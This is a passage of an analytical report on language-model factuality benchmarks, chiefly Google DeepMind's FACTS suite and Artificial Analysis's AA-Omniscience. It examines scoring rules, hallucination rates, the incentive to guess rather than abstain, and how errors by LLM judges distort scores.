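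The documents and requests are the same in both versions. What changed is the grading. Cheng and colleagues replaced the three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed their instructions. They tried out old and new judges on 320 responses that people had also rated. From the figures they report, one can work out how many of these responses each group approved:

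| | Share of the 320 responses approved |
|---|---|
| Version 1 judges (average of three) | 86% |
| Human raters | 79% |
| Version 2 judges (average of two) | 70% |

The new judges' approval rate for the same responses was therefore about 16 points lower, which is enough to explain the drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. They catch more unsupported claims than the old judges did but also reject more responses that people considered sound.

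Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Most of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's 69.0% and the 83.6% of late 2024 could come from version 2's stricter judges, rather than from Google's models getting much worse at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro also scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro within version 2, and those two scores are comparable because the same judges graded both models.

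A model can score well on Grounding without good recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 30.7% on Parametric but 69.9% on Grounding, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had the lowest Grounding scores, 36.2% and 29.3%. Both write out long reasoning before they answer, as do o1-mini and o1-preview, the two OpenAI models that came last in the first ranking. Reasoning alone can't be the cause of the low scores, because GPT-5 also reasons before answering and scored 69.6%.

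### Multimodal

The questions in the Multimodal test range from describing a scene to reading a chart or identifying an object. Questions about a picture often have no single short answer, so the test compares each response with the annotators' list of facts instead of one reference answer. The list contains essential facts, which a satisfactory answer needs, and non-essential background.

A judge model assesses the two conditions for passing separately. For coverage, it checks how many of the essential facts the response includes, with the threshold at half. For no contradiction, it checks the response against both the essential and the non-essential facts.

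Non-essential facts can therefore make a response fail, even though the response doesn't have to mention them. In one example, the model had to describe in detail a mural that shows the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the H and I in yellow so that they spell "hi". Its description included all four essential facts, but it placed the artist's signature in white text in the corner of the mural, whereas the annotators listed the name as black text below the mural. The response failed because of this detail and would have passed without it.

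The two verdicts bring out a difference between model families. Gemini models tend to include more of the essential facts, and GPT models tend to make fewer false statements. Since accuracy requires both, subtracting it from each of the other two scores gives the share of responses with only one of the faults:

| Outcome (% of responses) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Opus | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
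| Accurate | 46.1 | 44.1 | 39.2 | 25.7 |
| Enough essential facts, but a contradiction | 22.3 | 15.8 | 22.9 | 32.1 |
| No contradiction, but too few essential facts | 11.2 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Both faults | 20.4 | 19.5 | 26.0 | 35.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same accuracy, but they fail in different ways. GPT-5 gave answers that contained no false statements but left out essential facts almost twice as often as Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro more often included the essential facts but also said something false. Gemini 3 Pro may therefore be the better choice for a museum visitor who wants to know as much as possible about an exhibit, while someone who will copy the answer into a catalogue without checking it may prefer GPT-5. Grok 4's low score comes mostly from contradictions, which the judge found in 68% of its responses.

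### The locomotive with two dates

Another published example is a photograph of an orange diesel locomotive with the number 2203 on its front. The question is what it is and what year it was introduced. The two essential facts are that it is locomotive 2203 of the Sonora–Baja California Railway in Mexico and that it was introduced in 1949.

The model identified the locomotive correctly. It then wrote that the EMD FT line dates from 1939, that this engine dates from 1945, and that the Mexican railway bought it in 1964. The judge found that the response included only one of the two essential facts and clearly contradicted the other, so the response failed.

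However, railway records support the model's answer. The International Steam Pages, a website for railway enthusiasts, lists number 2203 as an EMD FT locomotive from 1945. Its first owner, an American railway called the Northern Pacific, traded it in to General Electric in 1964, and the Mexican railway acquired it from General Electric. The annotators may have confused it with the same railway's number 2201, a different model that arrived new in 1949, according to a museum plaque transcribed in the Historical Marker Database's *Diesel Electric Locomotive S-BC 2201*.

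The response therefore probably failed because it gave the right date. One example can't show how often the lists contain such mistakes, but it shows that a Multimodal score measures agreement with the annotators, who can be wrong.

### Grounded and true

The locomotive also provides a harder case of the difference between grounded and true answers. Suppose number 2203 was built in 1945, but a user uploads a museum leaflet that gives the year as 1949 and doesn't mention 1945. The user asks a model for the engine's age and tells it to rely only on the leaflet.

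| Response | True | Grounded in the leaflet | Grounding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It dates from 1949. | No | Yes | Pass |
| It dates from 1945. | Yes | No | Fail |
| It dates from 1939. | No | No | Fail |
| The leaflet gives 1949, but other records give 1945. | Yes | Only the first half | Fail |

Many people would find the last response the most useful, because it reports what is in the leaflet and warns of a likely mistake. It fails because the warning relies on outside knowledge. A lawyer who wants to know only what is in a contract may prefer this strictness, but a model that always follows the rule will also pass on every mistake in the documents it receives, without lowering its Grounding score.

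In Search, by contrast, the judge only compares the final answer with the reference answer. It does not check whether the web pages that the model found support the answer. In the boxing question, a model that put Kelsey's birth a year too early and Krogh's a year too late would still get the correct total of 5,821 and pass. So would a model that remembered all three birth years and never searched. But a model that accurately repeated a wrong birth year from a web page would fail, even though its answer was grounded in that page. The Search score therefore doesn't measure whether a model represents its web sources accurately.

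Multimodal combines the two standards. A response has to fit the image, which is a kind of grounding, but most questions also require knowledge that the image doesn't contain, such as when locomotive 2203 was built.

### What the suite leaves out

Cheng and colleagues say that the suite doesn't cover video or fast-changing information. The second gap matters most for Search, because the raters rejected any question whose answer was likely to change within five years. A fixed answer key requires this rule, but the rule excludes many of the things people use a search engine for, such as today's exchange rate, the current holder of a political office or the latest version of a regulation. To answer questions like these, a model has to detect when a web page is out of date, which it rarely needs to do for a fixed fact such as a boxer's year of birth.

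Web search is also the only tool the suite tests. Cheng and colleagues point out that other tools bring their own factual problems, citing a model that queries a knowledge base, a structured store of facts. A company might connect a model to its customer records this way. The model would have to choose the right query and interpret the result correctly, and none of the four tests measures whether it can.

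## Accuracy, abstention and hallucination rate

A model that doesn't know a boxer's year of birth can either guess or say that it doesn't know. A wrong guess and an "I don't know" count the same in the FACTS Score, because neither gives the correct year. However, a user can look elsewhere after an "I don't know" but may repeat a wrong year without checking it. Several other measures distinguish between these responses, and the same model can score well on one measure and badly on another.

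### Five measures of the same answers

Suppose a model takes a test of n questions. It answers c correctly and i incorrectly, and it abstains on a of them, meaning it declines to answer or says it doesn't know.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / n | Correct answers as a share of all questions |
| Abstention rate | a / n | Share of all questions that the model declined |
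| Attempted accuracy | c / (n − a) | Correct answers as a share of the questions it tried |
| F1 | c / (n − a/2) | A compromise between accuracy and attempted accuracy |
| Hallucination rate | i / (n − c) | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |

The FACTS paper calls the abstention rate the "hedging rate". F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, an average weighted toward the lower of the two. It equals the number of correct answers divided by a total that counts each abstention as half a question and each correct or wrong answer as a whole one.

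"Hallucination rate" has many definitions. This one, from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, covers only the questions a model failed to get right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of its answers were wrong.

Cheng and colleagues report accuracy, attempted accuracy, F1 and abstentions for FACTS Parametric, the closed-book test. The wrong answers follow by subtraction, and the hallucination rate follows from them. All figures are percentages:

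| Model | Accuracy | Abstained | Wrong | Attempted accuracy | F1 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 94 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 5.1 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 93 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 49.6 | 24.2 | 20 |

The "wrong" column includes a few responses that the judge model could not classify. Some accuracies differ by 0.1 from those in the main FACTS ranking.

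Gemini 2.5 Flash answers almost twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5 mini, but out of 1,000 questions it would also answer 643 wrongly, against 164 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini leaves more questions unanswered. Gemini 2.5 Flash is therefore the better choice for a quiz with no penalty for mistakes, while GPT-5 mini is better for someone who can look up the questions it leaves unanswered.

GPT-5 mini also has the higher attempted accuracy, 49.6% against 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this doesn't mean it has more factual knowledge. It attempted only a third of the questions, presumably the easiest for it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted nearly all of them. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the rest would have an attempted accuracy of 100%.

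Cheng and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with o3 and GPT-5. Accuracy puts o3 ahead by 1.3 points, a gap small enough to be chance, while GPT-5 leads by 6.1 points on attempted accuracy and 2.1 points on F1. The results differ because o3 tried 98.1% of the questions and GPT-5 tried 86.7%. With those 11.4 extra points of attempts, o3 got 1.3 points more right answers and 10.1 points more wrong ones. If o3 is treated as GPT-5 with some added guesses, only about one in nine of the guesses was right, though this comparison is rough because the two models don't know exactly the same facts.

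The same thing happens when models can search the web. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on FACTS Search, 83.8%, and answered 11.8% of the questions incorrectly. In the detailed Search results, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 69.8% correctly but only 8.0% incorrectly, because it declined to answer 22.2%. Cheng and colleagues note that Claude models seem to favor accuracy on attempted questions over overall accuracy.

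### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The paper by Kalai and colleagues on why models hallucinate has a second part, about scoring. Its argument starts from a small calculation. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, then the expected scores are:

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p, the probability of being correct, is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" scores zero.

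These small gains add up over a whole test. A model might reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 400 correctly. If it abstains on those 400, its accuracy is 60% and it makes no errors. If it guesses, on average its accuracy rises to 64% and it makes 360 errors. A developer who chooses between the two versions by accuracy will release the one that guesses.

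Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist through post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to give useful answers. Most benchmarks that developers compete on give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses looks better than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. In the FACTS paper, Cheng and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that guessing is the best strategy under plain accuracy, the measure the FACTS Score uses.

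The remedy is to take points away for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). The penalty therefore implies a confidence threshold, below which a model should abstain:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
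| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The SAT, the US college admission test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with five options, so a blind guess gained nothing on average. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. They want this in the main benchmarks because adding a few separate hallucination tests would do little while many other tests still reward guessing.

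F1 reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. It equals the number of correct answers divided by the average of the total number of questions and the number attempted. Guessing instead of abstaining therefore adds half a question to the denominator and, on average, the guess's probability of being right to the numerator. This raises F1 whenever that probability is more than half the current F1. GPT-5 has an F1 of 59.7% on Parametric, so any guess with more than about a 30% chance of being right would be expected to raise its score.

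### How far the argument holds

The calculation is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Models that compete on the same leaderboards abstain at very different rates, which would be unexpected if scoring rules determined the behaviour. On Parametric, abstention ranged from 1.4% for Gemini 3 Pro to 67.6% for GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's previous small reasoning model, o4-mini, abstained on only 10.5% of questions. OpenAI was thus able to release a model that declines far more questions, even though this lowers its score on accuracy leaderboards. This suggests that developers can choose to train against the guessing that scoring rules encourage.

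A penalty also prevents wrong answers only if a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Suppose a model estimates that chance at 80% for each of a group of questions, but it is really 40%. With a penalty of 3, the model will answer them all, because 80% is above the 75% threshold, and lose an average of 1.4 points on each one (0.4 − 3 × 0.6). The penalty correctly lowers the model's score, but stating it in the prompt doesn't prevent the errors unless the model's estimates improve.

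No single penalty suits every use, either. A wrong answer in a pub quiz is little worse than no answer, while a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a missing one. These scoring rules also class every response as either an answer or an abstention, so "Probably 1941, but check" scores the same as a confident "1941", even though the hedged version is often the most useful response a model can give.

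Results under two different instructions give some evidence of whether models adapt to the scoring rule. When Epoch AI began telling models that wrong guesses on SimpleQA Verified carried no penalty, they almost entirely stopped declining questions, so they can follow an instruction to guess. Telling models not to guess has worked much less well on Artificial Analysis's own benchmark.

### AA-Omniscience

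AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of professional and academic knowledge that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A language model, working through a series of automated steps, wrote the questions from authoritative sources and then revised them (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

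The revisions were meant to give each question a single answer and to test knowledge of the subject rather than of the source. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the last-modified date of the Python 3.13 documentation because an expert programmer would have no reason to know it. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many leading developers to make sure the set was hard enough, which was also the aim of the adversarial filtering for Parametric.

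Before each question, the model receives an instruction to answer only if it is confident, and an explanation that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model then puts the response into one of four categories. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

| Response | Category | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct | 1 |
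| 25 | Partially correct | 0 |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | −1 |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted | 0 |

The main result, the Omniscience Index, is the average number of points multiplied by 100:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / n

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero. An error loses one point, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The instructions don't include this threshold, so a model that treats "confident" as 90% sure will decline some questions that would have raised its index.

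In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, and only three of 36 models had an index above zero. The table shows four of the models. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. For GPT-5, this is 0.81 × 61% = 49%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Omniscience Index |
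|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 49 | 31 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39 | 81 | 49 | about −10 |

GPT-5 was as accurate as Grok 4 on this test but gave wrong answers to ten more questions in every hundred. It also scored below Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model with less than half its accuracy. Artificial Analysis had told all the models that abstaining was better than being wrong, but GPT-5 still gave wrong answers to four out of five questions that it couldn't answer correctly. Of the 36 models, the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. It is evidently easier to prompt a model to guess than to abstain, although Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis used different questions and mostly different models.

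Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score zero on the index, which would have placed it fourth. They consider this weakness acceptable because no real model comes close to declining every question.

Scoring Parametric in the same way would change its ranking. GPT-5 mini would score −0.4 (16.0 − 16.4) and rise from 14th to 7th of the 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash would score −33.7 and fall from 9th to 13th. GPT-5 would overtake o3, scoring 24.7 to o3's 15.9. Gemini 3 Pro would still lead, with 54.2. These figures are illustrative, since Cheng and colleagues describe no penalty for errors in that test, and a model told of one might have guessed less.

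### Two quirks of the hallucination rate

A model can have a low hallucination rate, however little it knows, by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%.

The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes, its hallucination rate rises to 10/30, or 33%.

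This matters for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models that combines nine benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that ranking, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model with 64 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 18 abstentions would get 6.4 + 2.5 = 8.9 points from these two components. If it then tried ten of the questions it had declined and got eight right and two wrong, its Omniscience Index would rise from 46 to 52. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 50% to 71%, and the two components would fall to 7.2 + 1.4 = 8.6 points. The model would therefore lose points in the overall ranking for attempts that succeed 80% of the time. For a model that abstains more and errs less, attempts with the same success rate would raise the score.

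### From version 1 to version 1.1

The top score on the Omniscience Index rose quickly after the launch, and much of the gain came from fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with an index of 13. Its accuracy was 54% and its hallucination rate was 88%, so it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had almost the same accuracy, 55%, but an index of 33 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Claude Fable 5 later led with an index of 43 and an accuracy of 65%, according to Artificial Analysis. It also answered about 22% wrongly, so its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came from answering more questions correctly.

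In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 private questions. The company removed the public questions and the "saturated" ones (those that models had come to answer too easily), revised faulty questions and added new ones. A separate public set gives almost the same results, with an average difference in index of 0.2 points across 86 models.

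Like the filter for Parametric, the removal of saturated questions lowers scores even though the models stay the same. Imagine a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 150 wrong, and declines 250. Now remove 100 questions that it answers correctly:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 600/1,000 = 60% | 500/900 = 56% |
| Omniscience Index | 45 | 39 |
| Hallucination rate | 150/400 = 37.5% | 150/400 = 37.5% |

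The actual effect of all the changes was smaller, with models' scores falling by an average of 2 points and a median of 0.6. But a benchmark that regularly removes questions models have learned to answer can show flat scores while the models improve, so the rise in the best accuracy from 39% to 68% in a year probably understates the progress.

The hallucination rate stays the same in this example because its calculation excludes correct answers. Removing easy questions therefore can't explain why the rate fell for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% on the old questions. On version 1.1 the rate was 4%. Corrections to faulty questions may have helped, but they should have helped other models too, and GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%. The cause is unclear, and rates from the two versions are best not compared.

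### The results since October 2026

Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on version 1.1 on 28 October 2026 with an index of 54. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that it has an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Carbon failed to answer 42% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of those, which is between 4% and 5% of all questions.

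For Claude Opus 5.5, the accuracy has to be worked out from its index of 48. If A is its accuracy, it answered half of the remaining 1 − A wrongly:

A − 0.5 × (1 − A) = 0.48, so A = 0.98 / 1.5 = 65%

It therefore answered about 17% of all questions wrongly, roughly four times as many as Carbon, though its accuracy was seven percentage points higher. On version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra's index was at most 46, the third-place score on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its hallucination rate was 50%, so its accuracy was at most 64% and it answered at least 18% of questions wrongly.

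| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | 4–5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 50 | 17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 69 | 22 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | 2 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | at most 64 | 50 | at least 18 | at most 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same index score, but Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model and gave about ten times as many wrong answers as Argon. They tie only because the index deducts one point for each wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would lead by 68 to 48. With a penalty of three points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Argon would lead by 42 to 2, although Fable 5.1 might guess less if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

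News reports sometimes get these rates wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two figures could not total more than 100%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) calls Carbon's rate the lowest among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. That description fits Argon, whose rate is 4%, so Voss probably gave Carbon the other Gemini model's figure. By coincidence, Carbon answered close to 4.2% of all questions wrongly.

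Hallucination rates did not fall in OpenAI's newer models as they did in Google's. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, but the article does not give the figure. The rise from GPT-6 Astra's 50% could come from higher accuracy alone, with no additional wrong answers. If GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and 18.5% wrong, a successor that got 68.6% right and the same 18.5% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 59%. If accuracy had stayed at 63%, a rate of 59% would mean about three more wrong answers in every hundred questions.

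## Automated judges and the score a flawless model would get

Google DeepMind used judge models to grade more than 108,000 responses from 15 models, which each answered 7,229 questions. A judge can fail a good response or pass a bad one. Because judges sometimes fail good responses, a model that never made a factual mistake would still score below 100%. Cheng and colleagues published enough data on their judges to estimate roughly how far below.

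### The judges

| Test | Judge | What the judge compares the response with | Published check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A short reference answer | None |
| Search | Gemini 2.0 Flash | A short reference answer | None |
| Grounding | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | The supplied document | 320 responses |
| Multimodal | One judge, not named | The annotators' list of facts and the image | Yes, sample size not given |

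Parametric and Search are the easiest tests to grade because their answers are short. The Parametric judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can also choose "unknown" if it is unclear whether a response matches the reference answer. It grades each response three times, and the score is the average. Averaging reduces random variation, but if the judge consistently misgrades a certain kind of answer, all three grades will contain the same mistake.

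Grading is much harder for Grounding, where a judge has to check a long response against a whole document. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates, so a response that only one judge passes counts as half a pass.

For Multimodal, Cheng and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts on coverage and contradictions separately. People marked which of the essential facts each response contained, and they went through each response sentence by sentence to look for contradictions.

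### How judge errors change a score

Suppose a judge passes a share s of the good responses and a share f of the bad ones. If a is the true share of good responses, then the expected score is:

score = s × a + f × (1 − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. A model with 95% good responses would score 87% with this judge, and a model with 40% good responses would score 54%. The judge understates the strong model's accuracy and overstates the weak one's, shrinking the gap from 55 points to 33. At a true accuracy of 75%, the score would be correct because the judge would fail as many good responses as it passed bad ones.

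A flawless model gives only good responses, so its expected score is s, the share of good responses that the judge passes.

### How the Grounding judges compared with people

The published percentages imply that people rated 252 of the 320 Grounding responses as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The table compares the two judges Cheng and colleagues chose with two they tried but did not choose, and with a hypothetical judge that passes every response. "Old" and "new" refer to the instructions from versions 1 and 2 of the test.

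| Judge (instructions) | Grounded responses passed | Ungrounded responses passed | Agreement with people | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new), chosen | 83.3% | 51.5% | 75.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 (new), chosen | 72.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (old) | 92.5% | 66.2% | 80.0% | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 (old) | 92.9% | 72.1% | 79.1% | 61.8 |
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 44.1 |

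Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying grounded responses and one for identifying ungrounded ones. They did not choose by agreement with people because most of the responses were grounded, so a useless judge that passed everything would agree with people more often than either of the chosen judges.

The choice was close, but it greatly affected the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old instructions was less than half a point behind on macro F1. As the only judge, it would have given a flawless model about 92%, whereas GPT-5 with the new instructions would give it about 73%. The wording of the instructions matters as much as the model. After the slight changes for version 2, the share of grounded responses that GPT-5 passed fell by 20 points.

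### An estimate for a flawless model

On Multimodal, the judge correctly passed 64.2% of the responses with adequate coverage and 82.3% of those without contradictions. It wrongly passed 17.4% of the responses with inadequate coverage and 21.7% of those with a contradiction.

The estimate below of what a flawless model would score is this report's own, since Cheng and colleagues do not calculate one. It assumes that the judges would grade a flawless model's responses the way they graded the good responses in the validation samples.

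| Test | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | (72.6 + 83.3) / 2 | 78% |
| Multimodal | 0.642 × 0.823 | 53% |
| Parametric | Assumed perfect | 100% |
| Search | Assumed perfect | 100% |
| FACTS Score | (78 + 53 + 100 + 100) / 4 | 83% |

The Multimodal figure also assumes that the judge's two errors are independent. If the judge tended to make both errors on the same responses, a flawless model could score as much as 64%. If the judge never made both on the same response, the model would score about 46%. Across this range, its FACTS Score would be between 81% and 86%.

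It is generous to assume that a flawless model would get full marks on Parametric and Search. It would lose points wherever the reference answer is wrong, as some were in SimpleQA, and the judges of these two tests must make some errors too. For every 1% of correct answers that each judge marked wrong, the FACTS Score would drop by half a point.

Real models also gain points from bad responses that the judges pass, so adding the missing 17 points to Gemini 3 Pro's 68.8% would be a mistake. If 75% of a model's Grounding responses were good, the judges would wrongly fail about 17% of all its responses and wrongly pass about 10%, for a net loss of 6 points.

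### Testing the estimate against real scores

The same validation data imply that the Grounding judges pass about 42% of ungrounded responses, on average. A model with no grounded responses should therefore score about 42%, but o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Solving the formula for *a*, the true accuracy, gives −16% for o3, which is impossible.

Some of this discrepancy may be chance, because the 42% comes from only 68 responses and could easily be off by 8 points or more. The judges also fail responses that don't meet the user's request, which lowers every model's score a little. But o3 must have written many grounded responses, so these two effects probably don't explain the whole discrepancy.

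More probably, the judges' error rates depend on what they are grading. A judge is more likely to miss a single slightly overstated sentence than five invented claims. If o3's ungrounded responses had more obvious faults than those in the validation sample, the judges would pass fewer than 42% of them. They may also have wrongly failed more of its good responses. o3 scored 69.9% under the version 1 judges and lost about 34 points when the judges changed, compared with about 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

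The Multimodal rates don't carry over either. If the judge recognised adequate coverage only 64.2% of the time, no model could be expected to score above 64.2% on coverage, but Gemini 3 Pro got 68.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.8%. Grok 4 Fast passed the contradiction check 22.0% of the time. If the judge passed 21.7% of contradictory responses, fewer than 1% of Grok 4 Fast's responses would be free of contradictions, which is hard to believe.

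The older Grounding judges offer a more direct check, because Jacovi and colleagues had already tested them on a different sample of about 400 responses. Averaged over the three judges, the results were:

| Sample | Grounded responses passed | Ungrounded responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and colleagues | 89% | 45% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 89% | 76% |

The instructions may have differed somewhat between the two tests. Still, the pass rate for bad responses changed by 31 points, while the rate for good ones stayed the same. This is mildly reassuring for the estimate, which depends only on good responses. But part of the stability was luck, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate for good responses fell by 10 points from the first sample to the second, and increases for the other two judges offset the drop.

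Scores on Grounding have so far stayed below the estimated ceilings. On version 1, where a flawless model would have scored about 89%, the highest known score was 87.8%. On version 2, where the estimated ceiling is 78%, GPT-5.2 led in March 2026 with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

The 83% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Gemini 3 Pro's coverage score exceeds one of the rates used to calculate it. A flawless model would write no borderline sentences, so the judges would probably pass more of its responses than they did in the validation samples. Some of the responses that people approved may also have contained unsupported claims that only the judges detected. If the judges passed 90% of a flawless model's Grounding responses and 70% of its Multimodal ones, its FACTS Score would be 90%. The exact ceiling is uncertain, but it would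 be close to 100% only if the judges were nearly perfect.

### Do judges favour their own family?

Jacovi and colleagues found that the three judge models for version 1 of Grounding rated their own responses 3.23% higher, on average, than those of other models. The researchers used several judges to reduce this bias, and Cheng and colleagues used two in version 2 for the same reason.

The judges differed in strictness by much more than this self-preference. Before the check for evasive answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 84% of the nine models' responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77% and GPT-4o 68%. However, a judge that favours its own responses can change the ranking, while a uniformly strict one lowers every model's score.

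Both current Grounding judges also compete on the test, where they placed second and third of the 15 models. If each judge favored itself by about 3 points, its average score from the two judges would rise by about 1.6 points. That could change the order of closely ranked models, but it can't explain GPT-5's 7.5-point lead over Claude 4.5 Opus, which has no judge from its own family. Having GPT-5 as a judge also didn't help GPT-5.1 much, which scored only 50.0%.

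For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades with those of a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4. The panel produced the same ranking, so they kept the single judge for simplicity.

This is good evidence that the choice of judge did not decide the order of the models. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, since a judge could add two points to every Gemini model without changing any ranks. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had one of the panel's three votes, and the comparison did not involve people. However, a reference answer like "Tommy Morgan" leaves little room for interpretation, and so for favouritism, while Grounding and Multimodal leave much more.

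### Whether one error rate fits all models

If judges made the same errors on every model, researchers could correct the scores by solving the formula for *a*. Epidemiologists have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models, using error rates estimated from a sample that people have also graded.

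Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which an automated judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge could tell Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, but could hardly do so for Gemma's.

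This was an extreme case, but the FACTS judges could have a milder version of the problem. Suppose 90% of both Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Gemini 3 Pro's Grounding responses were good. If the judges' pass rate for good responses were about 6 points lower for Gemini 3 Pro, that alone would produce the 5-point gap between the models' scores. This might happen if the newer model wrote longer or more loosely worded answers. Separate validation samples for each model would show whether the judges treat them differently, and Fiedler recommends collecting these before applying one correction to several models.

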